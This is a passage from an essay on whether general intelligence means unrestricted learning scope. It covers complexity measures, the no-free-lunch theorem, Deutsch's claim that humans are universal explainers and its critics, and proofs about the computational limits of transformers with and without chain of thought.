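The score has other difficulties. Nobody can compute K, and its value depends on the programming language that the definition takes as its reference. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, objects that a suitable choice of reference machine can make any software agent optimal by this measure. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests a partial remedy, which is to replace K with a quantity that Levin proposed:

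Kt(x) = the smallest value of l(p) + log₂ t(p) over all programs p that output x,

where t(p) is the program's running time. An 80-bit program that runs for 2^20 steps, about a million, counts the same as a 100-bit program that runs for one. Kt is computable, and it is also the logarithm of the time Levin search would take to find x, apart from checking.

### Must a general learner be Turing-complete?

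A test for general intelligence can set conditions on a system's architecture instead of scoring its behaviour. Özkural (2018) proposes several such conditions in *The Foundations of Deep Learning with a Path Towards General Intelligence*. The first, "completeness", requires that the models a general learner can acquire form a Turing-complete class, meaning that together they can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. He argues that if much of the space of programs is out of the system's reach, the convergence proof for Solomonoff's method no longer applies, so accurate predictions are no longer guaranteed.

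Something like this condition follows from the criterion, at least if domains can demand any computation. A learner that can acquire only programs that stop after a thousand steps will have a ceiling in any domain where good answers take longer to compute, however much data it gets. Extendable memory matters for the same reason, and Özkural mentions adding external memory to neural networks as a way to widen the class of programs they can acquire. No physical machine is strictly Turing-complete, because its memory is finite, so the condition makes sense only if memory counts as a resource.

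There is no computable list of exactly those programs that always finish, so a learner that includes all of them must also include some that don't, and it can't always tell which are which. This is why Solomonoff's method is incomputable.

The condition is not sufficient either. An office computer with enough memory can run any program, but it has no learning rule for finding one. Levin search can find programs, but it may take so long that this ability is of little use. Özkural recognises this, since his other postulates include cumulative learning from one task to the next and a practical approximation of Solomonoff induction, which is infeasible because the computation it needs grows exponentially.

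### The no-free-lunch theorem

Completeness is about what a system could learn. Some people take the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, to show that no system could be general.

A Boolean function of two bits assigns 0 or 1 to each of the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 such functions. A learner sees the correct output for three of the inputs and has to guess the fourth. Suppose it sees these:

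| Input | Output shown | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | hidden | 1 | 0 |

Exactly two of the sixteen functions fit, OR and XOR, and they disagree about the hidden output, so a guess of 1 is right only for OR and a guess of 0 only for XOR. Each of the eight possible sets of three outputs likewise fits two functions, and any guess is right for one of them. So any learner that always makes a definite guess is right for eight functions and wrong for eight, whether it is brilliant or deliberately guesses against the evidence. A learner that tosses a coin also averages 50 percent.

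As with the coin-toss table, this result doesn't limit what the learner can eventually learn. The theorem averages over all functions with equal weight, while the criterion applies to each domain separately and allows the learner more data. Once the learner has seen the fourth output, it has the complete function, whichever of the sixteen it is.

The theorem does limit *learning efficiency*, which is how much skill a system gains from a given amount of data, practice or computation. A learner that guesses right about OR after three examples must guess wrong about XOR after the same three, so it needs the fourth example to learn XOR. Any learner that does better than chance on unseen cases in some domains must do worse than chance in others, by the same total amount. A single system can therefore have unrestricted scope, but it can't learn quickly in every domain.

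### Real domains are not random

The theorem is weak as an argument about the world because it weights all functions equally. Suppose OR occurs three times as often as XOR. A learner that sees the three outputs in the table and guesses 1 will then be right 75 percent of the time. Chollet observes that the tasks that matter in our universe aren't uniformly distributed, because the laws of physics make the universe a specialised environment.

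Goldblum and colleagues developed this reply in a 2024 paper on no-free-lunch theorems and Kolmogorov complexity, the shortest-program measure that Legg and Hutter use. They argued that real data tends to be far more compressible than data drawn at random, and that neural networks are also biased toward simple patterns. A function of ten bits is a table of 1,024 outputs. There are 2^1024 such tables but fewer than 2^1014 descriptions that are more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one table in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. The average over all functions is therefore almost entirely an average over noise that nobody will want to learn, whereas rules that people actually use, such as "the number is even" or "most of the switches are on", take only a few words to describe.

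Later work gives the reply some experimental support. Sterkenburg describes a study by Mingard and colleagues (2025) of fully connected neural networks, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. They set the networks' weights at random and recorded which Boolean functions the networks computed. A function's probability roughly halved with each extra bit in its description, whose length they estimated with a standard compression method. So these networks are more likely to compute simple functions even before training. If real data is simple in the same sense, this would help explain why they do so well on new cases.

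Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff's theory adds anything to this explanation. Any computable predictor can be described as favouring whatever is short in some code, so a preference for simplicity explains little until the code is specified. He thinks the finding identifies one particular bias, and researchers still have to work out which data it suits. That seems right, and it limits what the reply shows. One learner may be efficient in a very wide range of real domains, but showing this requires evidence from those domains.

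Compressible data can also be practically impossible to learn, because a short description limits how much data a learner needs but not how much computation. Cryptographers use generators that turn a short secret key into a long string of digits that looks random. With a 100-bit key and a fairly short generator, the whole string has a short description, so Solomonoff's method would make only a limited number of mistakes in predicting it. But if the generator is secure, a learner with feasible computing time predicts the digits no better than chance.

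### Limiting the resources

The natural response is to require that a system have no ceiling within feasible resources. Let F be the most data, time and memory that anyone could realistically provide. Under this bounded version, a system has a ceiling if its best performance within F falls short of the best that any possible system could reach within F by more than some small margin.

This deals with Levin search. With 10^18 steps a second, the bound guarantees that it will find programs up to these lengths:

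| Time available | If the program and check take one step | If they take a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| one second | 59 bits | 39 bits |
| one day | 76 bits | 56 bits |
| one year | 84 bits | 64 bits |
| 13.8 billion years, the age of the universe | 118 bits | 98 bits |

Even 118 bits is less than fifteen characters of text. Any program that could translate French would surely be much longer, so Levin search has no realistic prospect of learning French, although a child can.

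But if the bounded version still requires success in every domain, no system can meet it. A program with French already built in will beat any learner that has only a week to pick it up, and for any F there are domains in which a specialist starts far enough ahead to stay ahead. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so they reject definitions of AGI whose scope is anything computable. This argument works against a version of the criterion with a fixed budget, but not against the original, which allows fresh resources for every domain.

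The remaining question is in how many domains a system has no bounded ceiling, and the answer is a matter of degree. A computer a thousand times faster would add about ten bits to every entry in the table, and there is no reason to say that generality begins at 84 bits rather than 85. The budget is also a choice. A human lifetime of practice is sensible for comparing machines with people, but a system that takes 200 years to learn everything worth knowing would fail with that budget and pass with a slightly larger one.

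Several researchers treat intelligence as a matter of degree and focus on efficiency. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, and Goldfeder and colleagues propose measuring how fast it adapts to new tasks. Bennett starts from Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, and counts energy as well as data. He criticizes the claim that larger models and more data will eventually work, writing that "eventually is doing all the work". This criticism applies even more strongly to Levin search.

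Counting domains also requires deciding how to weight them, a problem the original criterion avoided. Bennett's way of comparing systems partly avoids it too. He calls system A more adaptable than B if A completes every task that B completes and others besides, which requires no weights. But this leaves many pairs of systems unranked. If the tasks include beating Kasparov at chess within ten years, for example, Deep Blue can complete one that the child probably can't, but it can't learn French as the child can, so neither is more adaptable.

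## Whether the human mind has unrestricted scope

Voss's only evidence that a system could learn anything was the human mind. Most people who write about general intelligence rely on the same example, but it may not be a good one. A child who learns chess, French and long division has a very wide scope, but she fails the criterion if there is a limit to what she can learn in even one domain, and a lifetime is too short to test them all.

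David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computation, argues that the human mind has unrestricted scope. He calls people *universal explainers*, meaning that they can explain anything that has an explanation.

### Deutsch's argument

*David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion of his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), reproduces the core of the argument. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied that this could not be so. If our brains are too slow or too small, he argued, computers can supply the missing speed and memory, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If no amount of speed or memory would be enough, then in his view Rees is claiming that the world is inexplicable, which is no better than appealing to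 the supernatural.

With the premises that Deutsch supplied elsewhere, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A universal computer can emulate any physical process in as much detail as anyone likes, given enough time and memory.
2. The brain is itself a universal computer, so it can run any program that any other mind runs, unless it lacks the speed or memory.
3. Technology can supply the missing speed and memory.
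4. People can create explanations, and this ability extends to everything that anyone could understand.
5. So no being could understand something that people could never understand.

In "Creative Blocks", an essay the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, Deutsch says the first premise follows from the known laws of physics. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) used the second and third premises to conclude that human brains "can think anything that AGIs can", apart from differences in speed and memory that technology can equalise.

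The fourth premise depends on what an explanation is. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion of the full essay, quotes his example. He had seen the year on a calendar thousands of times, and it had always begun with 19, but he wasn't surprised when years started to begin with 20. Someone who only extrapolated from past calendars would have been surprised. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Deutsch holds that people reach explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and he thinks this ability is what makes them people.

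Deutsch believes that our ancestors could already think creatively during the hundreds of thousands of years when almost nothing changed, and that so little changed because their cultures trained children to fear anything new. A universal explainer might therefore never explain anything that its parents hadn't. This fits well with a criterion that ignores current performance, but it also means that no record of failure, however long, could count against his claim that humans are universal explainers.

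### What the premises support

The first premise, that a computer can emulate a brain, doesn't imply the second, that a brain can emulate every computer. A separate reason to believe the second is that a person with enough paper can carry out any program's instructions one at a time. But that person may have no idea what the program does. A participant in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* wrote that with an infinite notebook and infinite time he could probably compute A(5, 5) without understanding the result. (A is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that A(4, 2) already has 19,729 digits.) Similarly, someone could emulate an alien's brain on paper and still not understand what the alien understands.

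Deutsch agrees that universal hardware isn't enough. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he guesses that someone could program an ape with a fully human intellect by making intricate changes to its neurons. If so, an ape's brain satisfies the second premise nearly as well as ours does, even though apes can't explain anything.

He also considers whether some minds might have special hardware, such as a part of the brain for love or mathematical insight. He answers that such a part could only exchange electrical signals and chemicals with the rest of the brain, so an artificial device could do its job for someone born without it. That seems plausible, but under the criterion the result wouldn't count as the person's own ability, because engineers would have installed a new part. The device would show that a person could be turned into a mind that understands more. Whether people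 can reach the same understanding by learning depends on the fourth premise.

Deutsch holds that premise rather tentatively. In the book, he calls it a guess that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer, and grants that there might be other levels of universality, with humans possibly at one of the lower ones. Patel illustrated this possibility with a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping on the handle. The cat seems to guess and test, so perhaps it has a limited form of creativity, and perhaps ours is limited too, though less so. Deutsch answered that a sophisticated inherited program can handle unfamiliar scenes, as when a wolf chases a rabbit through a forest it has never seen. He may be right about cats, but that doesn't show that creativity has no levels.

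Patel also asked what could falsify the claim that all interesting problems are soluble. Deutsch said that no experiment could, since it is a philosophical theory, but that every claim of insolubility he knows of is a bad explanation. Anyone can say "perhaps we can never know" about anything, he argued, so a limit is worth believing in only if there is an argument for it, as there is for undecidable propositions in mathematics. He added that even an undecidable function in the laws of physics wouldn't stop physicists, because they could write it as f(x) and study its properties without being able to calculate its values. It is reasonable to demand an argument for a limit, but a limit may exist even if nobody has explained why.

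Patel asked whether people who struggle with everyday tasks could explain quantum computing. He cited a survey in which 21 to 24 percent of Americans were at the lowest level of literacy, where people can't total a bank deposit slip. Deutsch replied that, brain damage aside, the obstacle must be software, by which he meant what people know, want and have absorbed from their culture. He mentioned a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he will never want it enough. Patel countered that the IQ scores of identical twins who grew up apart have a correlation of about 0.8, and Deutsch suggested that some unidentified trait might affect how adults treat these twins.

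Deutsch's reply looks weak, and he didn't need to contest the point. Literacy and IQ scores measure current performance. Even if genes explained all the differences in these scores, people might differ only in how quickly they learn, and Deutsch's argument already makes an exception for speed and memory.

### Problems and mysteries

Several prominent thinkers argue that Rees's worry must be correct because human minds have a particular structure. Vlerick (2014) sets out three versions of this argument in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*.

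The linguist Noam Chomsky divides open questions into problems, which people could solve, and mysteries, which they can't solve because of the way their minds work. He reasons by analogy with language. Children hear too little speech to work out its grammar from it alone, so he thinks they are born with restrictions on what a grammar can be. These restrictions make human languages easy to acquire and put other possible languages out of a child's reach. He supposes that a "science-forming faculty" similarly makes some theories easy to find and puts others out of reach.

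The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that minds are *epistemically bounded*, meaning that there are true and significant things they can't believe. He reasoned that a mind must have some structure, because things with almost none, such as bricks, learn nothing. But he couldn't see how a mind could have structure without being restricted in what it can think.

Colin McGinn, who coined the term *cognitive closure* for this condition, went further and proposed where the limits are. He argues that people understand things by breaking them into elements and finding the laws by which the elements combine. He thinks we can't understand how brains produce consciousness, because conscious states aren't combinations of brain parts in this sense. The explanation would be natural but beyond our understanding. If this view is coherent, Deutsch is wrong to treat every claim of a permanent limit on human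 understanding as an appeal to the supernatural.

Vlerick accepts that our minds rule out some ways of representing the world, but he denies that any part of the world must therefore be out of reach. For example, a bat locates a wall by its echo, and a person who can't represent the wall that way can still see it. A restriction puts something out of reach only if it rules out every representation that would work. Vlerick also objects that sciences built on statistics, such as epidemiology, don't seem to fit McGinn's account of human thought. He claims only that these arguments fail to establish any blind spots, not that people have none.

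Artificial neurons illustrate the difference between restricting the form of knowledge and restricting its scope. A single threshold unit and a network with a hidden layer both restrict the form that knowledge can take, but only the single unit's restriction prevents it from computing XOR. Proving this required an exact description of the unit's architecture. Nobody has a description of the human mind precise enough to prove in a similar way that its scope is restricted or that it is unrestricted.

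Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, argue that discussions of "closure" confuse two conditions. In representational closure, people can never form an accurate theory of some part of the world. In imaginative closure, they have the theory but can't grasp it intuitively. Mathematicians can prove that a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, has 16 corners and 32 edges, but they probably can't picture one as they picture a cube. Boudry and colleagues point out that McGinn's evidence is mostly that we find the relation between mind and brain baffling, which suggests imaginative closure at most. Physicists also find quantum mechanics baffling, yet its predictions are extremely accurate.

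The same facts about quantum mechanics can suggest that human understanding has limits. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* argues that physicists accept the theory because it works, even though most of them can't make sense of it. Deutsch says he can make sense of it through the many-worlds interpretation, in which a particle takes every path open to it in different universes. But the article says very few other physicists find this interpretation compelling.

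Under the criterion, imaginative closure matters only if it lowers a score. Someone who answers every question about tesseracts correctly has no ceiling in four-dimensional geometry, even if they can't visualize a tesseract. Imaginative closure is harder for Deutsch to dismiss, because his claim is about understanding.

Boudry and colleagues also object that arguments for closure consider only a single, unaided brain. People can't see ultraviolet light or model the climate in their heads, but detectors and computers let them study both. People also think in groups. Probably no single scientist understands everything that went into discovering the Higgs boson, a particle found with an enormous accelerator, but the scientific community does. Since people can combine such aids in endless ways, Boudry and colleagues say that anyone who calls something a permanent mystery should show that no possible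 combination would bring us closer to solving it.

This demand is nearly impossible to meet, because the list of combinations never ends. It is a fair reply to someone who is certain that a mystery is permanent, but the claim that humans have no ceiling anywhere is equally sweeping and also needs evidence. Boudry and colleagues expect that if science has limits, it will slow down as discoveries require more resources, rather than stop suddenly. If progress slowed but never levelled off below the best possible result, there would be no ceiling.

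### Whether paper extends a mind or replaces it

Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, imagines a company whose new "human-level" AI can't multiply 317 by 913. The company defends the AI by saying that most people can't either. Most people can't do it in their heads, but anyone who remembers long multiplication can work out on paper that the answer is 289,421.

Paper serves as memory for the person using it, like the tape of a Turing machine. It doesn't change their brain, and they decide what to write, read it back and do every step using a skill they learned. Because memory is a resource, adding paper removes a limit without creating a new system. A pocket calculator is different because it does the multiplication itself. Its owner can get the right answer without multiplying anything, just as someone who hires an interpreter can communicate without knowing the language.

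The other aids that Boudry and colleagues discuss can be sorted in a similar way:

| Aid | What it supplies | Effect on the person's own scope |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | storage | removes a memory limit |
| Geiger counter | clicks in place of radiation that nobody can sense | none, but more information is available to learn from |
| Calculator or climate model | the steps of the calculation | none in calculating, since the machine does it |
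| Colleagues | storage, steps and ideas | none directly, but the group may have a wider scope than any member |

Paper can extend a person's understanding only so far. A participant in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* objected that if Einstein was cleverer with a pencil, the extra understanding belonged to Einstein and the pencil together, unless the important points ended up back in his head. Paper can store a million-line proof, but a reader can take in only a few lines at a time and might check every line without seeing why the theorem is true.

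Calculation is easier to extend because it breaks into small steps. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Chollet gives multiplying 10-digit numbers as an example of a task that needs more working memory than people have. On paper, it takes a hundred products of single digits and some addition.

Every computation breaks into small steps that a person can do on paper. Someone with unlimited time, paper and patience could therefore carry out Levin search by hand, or any other universal learner that a computer can run, and repeat each step to catch mistakes. They would then have no ceiling in any domain where the learner has none, provided that the domain set no deadline and gave them the information in a form they could write down. But meeting the criterion this way requires only the ability to follow instructions. Hassabis called the brain general in roughly this sense.

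### LeCun and Hassabis

In the exchange of December 2025, LeCun called the generality of human intelligence an illusion, and Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder reports that Hassabis conceded that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any practical system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning. But he stood by his claim about learning anything computable with enough time and memory, and said that brains and large AI models are both approximate Turing machines.

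LeCun replied that the disagreement was largely about words, according to a report on the trading platform Webull. He objected to using "general" to mean "human-level" because he considers humans extremely specialised. He agreed that the brain is Turing-complete in theory, but said that it is very inefficient at most computational problems.

LeCun took a less generous view of the human mind's scope in a February 2026 paper with Goldfeder, Wyder and Shwartz-Ziv. They call it "far from an obvious fact" that brains are even approximately Turing-complete. They add that this would be irrelevant anyway, because with finite memory, time and attention people can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

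A person who can follow instructions is Turing-complete when given unlimited paper, but a brain alone isn't, because its memory is finite. Hassabis is therefore right if "enough memory" includes notebooks. LeCun is right that people can't handle most problems with the resources they have, but neither can any other finite system, so this doesn't show that humans are especially specialised.

Chess is offered as evidence that human abilities are limited. "We suck," LeCun said of human chess on the podcast, because people are too slow and lack the memory needed to explore the tree of possible moves. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest player ever, is good at chess only for a human, since it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays far better. Hassabis said it was amazing that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved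 for hunting and gathering. Its invention is evidence that the human mind has wide scope, but it doesn't bear on whether human abilities have a limit.

Carlsen's losses to computers don't settle whether the human mind has unrestricted scope. If LeCun's diagnosis is right, Carlsen lacks speed and memory, and a person can make up for both with paper and enough time. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. Someone working by hand at one position a second would need 6.3 years to match one second of its search, and about 1,140 years to match three minutes. In chess without a clock, this would greatly delay the person's moves but wouldn't limit what they could eventually work out.

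Tournament chess has a clock, and if the clock is part of the domain, waiting doesn't help. Engineers can run a chess program on faster processors, but Carlsen's neurons have a more or less fixed speed, so he has a ceiling in tournament chess. The same goes for every domain with a deadline too short for human thought. Deutsch would have him use technology to think faster. But a chess engine would be playing in his place, and engineers would have to rebuild him to give him faster neurons.

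### Counting the functions a brain can hold

Goldfeder and colleagues' second argument is that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. For example, a function might take 50 bits of input, about the number of pixels in a 7 × 7 black-and-white image, and answer yes or no. Unless it has a short description, it has to be stored as a table of 2^50 (about 1.1 × 10^15) entries, which takes 141 terabytes at one bit per entry.

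There are 2^(2^50) such tables. A memory of M bits can be in only 2^M different states, so it can represent at most 2^M of them. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that a brain can store 10^15 bits. Then the share of these functions that it could ever represent is at most

2^(10^15) / 2^(2^50) ≈ 2^(−1.26 × 10^14),

which, written as a decimal, has about 38 trillion zeros after the point. Learning even one arbitrary table is hopeless. Someone who memorised an entry every second for eighty years would know about two entries in every million, and would score 50.0001 percent on a random test by guessing the rest.

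The arithmetic is right, but it isn't specific to brains. A computer with 10^15 bits of storage could represent only the same tiny fraction of the functions. If people may use paper, the only obstacle is the table's length. It would fill 225 billion pages at 5,000 digits a page and take 36 million years to copy out at one entry a second.

A patternless table is also probably not a domain in any useful sense. As with the coin-toss table, the only way to do better is to memorise more entries. There is nothing to explain, so failing at it doesn't count against a universal explainer. Memorising arbitrary tables in general might be a domain, since people compete at feats of memory. An unaided brain has a limit there that a computer with expandable storage lacks, but human memory was known to be limited without a counting argument.

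Goldfeder and colleagues say that people feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. That may well be true, but counting the missing functions can't show whether any of them matter. A better counterexample would be a pattern that some other system can learn and people can't.

### Patterns that people may be unable to learn

Yampolskiy looks for such counterexamples. He defines an agent as general if it can learn anything another agent can learn, which is very close to the criterion, so one failure disqualifies humans. He lists things narrow programs can already do, such as estimating someone's age and sex from an image of the retina, or recovering a password from the sound of typing. He says people without computers can't do these things "to any degree" and probably couldn't learn to.

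Yampolskiy describes programs that succeed at these tasks, but no experiment in which people practised them for years and failed. He suggests estimating how long a person would need to learn a task, and counting it as impossible if that is more than 120 years. This would show that a human life is too short to learn the task, not that the human mind is incapable of it. A person could also work through a program's arithmetic on paper, given the brightness of every point in a retinal image, and get the same estimate of age, though they probably couldn't tell the age by looking at the image.

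He also concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. This doesn't follow from his definition, because a system that can learn everything may not have learned much yet.

Another of his examples, which he takes from Chollet, is planning a route through a set of cities. People are fairly good at finding a short route, but they do worse at finding the longest one than a program that always goes to the farthest unvisited city. This gap in human ability is odd but small, because anyone who hears the program's rule can follow it with a ruler and match the program at once.

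The most troubling case is a thought experiment by LeCun, which Yampolskiy quotes. The optic nerve carries about a million fibres from each eye towards the brain. LeCun imagines cutting the nerve and inserting a device that reconnects the fibres in a random, permanent order. The brain still receives all the information, but neighbouring points in the scene no longer reach neighbouring places in the brain. He says that the visual cortex would never learn to see as well as ours does, even if this were done in infancy, because its connections are mostly local.

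Unlike the 50-bit table, this task has a great deal of pattern. A complete description of the scramble takes about 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 megabytes, and the rest of the visual world is unchanged. The scramble would make no difference on average to a neural network that connected every input to every unit in its first layer and started with random weights, because nothing in that network's initial structure depends on which inputs are neighbours. So if LeCun is right about the cortex, other systems could learn a task that people couldn't. He calls the example a quasi-mathematical demonstration, but it depends on how thoroughly an infant's cortex can rewire itself, and he offers no data on that.

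Scientists could undo the scramble quite easily if they could record from the fibres. They would give each of the million points in the scene a 20-digit binary number and then show 20 flashes. The first flash would light up every point whose first digit is 1, the second every point whose second digit is 1, and so on. Each fibre's sequence of on and off would then give the number of its point, and a second device could put the fibres back in order. But the patient couldn't do this with a notebook, because people can't tell what a single nerve fibre is doing and so couldn't write it down.

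## Whether language models have structural ceilings

The case of the scrambled optic nerve is hard to settle because nobody has an exact description of the cortex. Engineers do have an exact description of a language model, so theorists can prove things about it, as Minsky and Papert did about perceptrons. Since 2019 they have found several ceilings, but most of these apply to a more restricted machine than the chatbots people use.

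Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a list of numbers that reflects the token and its position. It then passes these lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones, and a small network transforms the result at each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final position to choose the next token, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. A longer text requires more computation in each layer but doesn't add layers, so a model with 80 layers does 80 rounds of processing before it writes its next token, whether the question had ten words or a hundred thousand.

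### What one pass can compute

The early theorems concerned parity, the property that had been difficult for perceptrons. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, started with "hard" attention, where each position takes information only from the position with the highest score. He showed that fixing a small share of the input bits can control where successive layers attend, until the answer depends on only a few of the remaining bits, however long the string is. Flipping any of the other unfixed bits then changes the parity but not the answer, so no hard-attention transformer can compute the parity of long strings.

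Real transformers use soft attention, which spreads its weight over many positions, and Hahn proved a weaker result for these. Changing one of n symbols shifts the output by an amount on the order of 1/n, so the network's confidence falls towards chance as the string grows, but its answers might still all be correct. Chiang and Cholak (2022) confirmed this in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* by constructing a transformer that recognises parity perfectly. They also kept its confidence from falling by using layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the numbers inside the network.

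A transformer needs more than one layer to compute parity. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) counted how many single-bit flips would change a network's answer, averaged over all strings of length n. For parity the number is n, since every flip changes the answer, but for a one-layer transformer it grows only slightly faster than the square root of n. Two layers are enough under some impractical assumptions, and they built a four-layer version that does not need those assumptions.

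Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, found that a single pass of a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. The result assumes a fixed number of layers, and numbers whose length in digits grows with log n for an input of n tokens, which is about enough to store a position in the text. TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits of logic gates can solve, if the number of gates grows no faster than some power of n and each gate can check whether enough of its inputs are on. Roughly, these are the problems that many processors working in parallel could solve in a fixed number of rounds. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to precision far beyond anything practical.

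TC⁰ probably doesn't include solving a system of linear equations or finding out whether a network of one-way streets contains a route from one place to another. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of these results, notes that nobody has proved TC⁰ to be smaller than the class of all problems solvable in time bounded by a power of n. Most theorists believe it is smaller, but the ceiling for linear equations is conditional until someone proves it.

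Transformers have an unconditional ceiling at lower precision. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the network rounds to a fixed number of bits after every operation, much as real hardware does. The network can then solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no counting gates, and parity is known to lie outside it. The constructed parity networks avoid this limit only because their numbers become more precise as the string gets longer. A transformer that uses ordinary 16-bit or 32-bit numbers and has to answer at once therefore cannot compute parity for arbitrarily long strings.

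All these limits apply only to inputs that are long enough, so the proofs don't rule out perfect answers on strings of fifty bits. Merrill and Sabharwal also note that their theorem does not cover a model that reads its own output, as every chatbot does.

### Writing the steps down

Someone who wants the parity of a long string can go through it one bit at a time and keep a running total, writing 1 while the number of ones so far is odd and 0 while it is even. For the string 101101, it goes like this:

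| Next bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last total is the answer, and here it is even. Each new total is the XOR of the previous total and the next bit, which a network with one hidden layer can compute. A transformer that writes its totals as tokens therefore only has to do an easy step for each token. The number of layers limits how much it can compute per token, but a million-bit string gives it a million tokens to work with. Li and colleagues note that writing a result down and reading it back resets the depth to zero. The text has to carry information, though. In an earlier experiment that they cite, models that had to print a row of dots before answering did no better than models that answered immediately.

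Researchers call such written steps a *chain of thought*. A transformer can use one to simulate any Turing machine by writing a token for each of the machine's steps. Each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved along its tape. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the past moves to get that position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads the symbol it wrote then.

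How much this adds depends on the number of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out several of the cases in this table in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, and Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the others. The number of layers is fixed in every row.

| Written steps for n input tokens | Precision | Attention | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | fixed | soft | only those in AC⁰ |
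| none | grows with log n | soft | only those in TC⁰ |
| about log n | grows with log n | soft | still only those in TC⁰ |
| about n | grows with log n | averaging | parity and every other pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can check, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| any power of n | grows with log n | averaging | exactly those solvable in a time bounded by a power of n |
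| unlimited | grows with log n | soft | anything a Turing machine can compute |

"Averaging" attention divides its weight equally among the positions that tie for the highest score. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions also need a slightly unusual form of layer normalisation, and attention that looks only at positions before the current one. The last row comes from a 2026 paper by Jiang and colleagues, who removed the need for idealised attention.

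Precision that grows with the input is a problem for the criterion, because engineers would have to build a new network for longer inputs. Newer work largely resolves this. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) cites constructions by Li and Wang from 2025 and 2026 in which the transformer's size in bits stays constant. The *context window*, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, has to grow instead, and it is a form of memory.

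A limit on the number of steps does restrict a transformer. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that for any reasonable budget r(n) of at least n steps, and any ε > 0, however small,

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε)),

where CoT(r(n)) is the class of yes-or-no problems that transformers can solve with a number of steps proportional to r(n). Some problems can therefore be solved with n^1.01 steps but not with any fixed multiple of n. Converting transformers into Turing machines and back loses so much efficiency that it only separates a budget from its ninth power. To get the finer result, Le and colleagues assumed that n and n^1.01 steps were equally powerful, then padded the inputs with blank symbols to show that n^1.01 and n^1.02 would be equally powerful too. Repeating this would eventually contradict the coarse result. A model that always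 stops after ten tokens of reasoning per token of input therefore has a ceiling, unless someone can raise the limit without changing anything else, in which case it is only short of resources.

Real context windows are finite. Kolaitis and Sengupta give the example of 256,000 tokens, enough to hold a string of 128,000 bits along with its running totals. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1,280,000 ways to fill such a window, so a model with fixed weights and no external storage has a finite, though enormous, number of states. A person without paper is limited in the same way.

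Mistakes also accumulate. If a model gets each running total wrong once in a thousand steps, its final answer after 1,000 steps is right only 57 percent of the time. This is a ceiling only if the error rate can't be reduced. Taking a majority vote among several attempts at each step would reduce it, as long as the errors are independent.

### Weights that exist but that training misses

The theorems about transformers, like the universal approximation theorems, show only that suitable weights exist. Training usually fails to find weights that compute parity in a single pass.

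Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, asked how much of the space of possible weights computes a given function on strings of every length with a fixed margin of confidence. For parity, that region has zero volume, so a network with random weights will almost certainly not compute it. The same is true of the simple task of checking whether a string starts with a 1. For both functions, every string contains at least one bit whose flip would change the answer, but for almost all networks there are many strings where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Kövér and colleagues conclude that transformers can't learn such functions.

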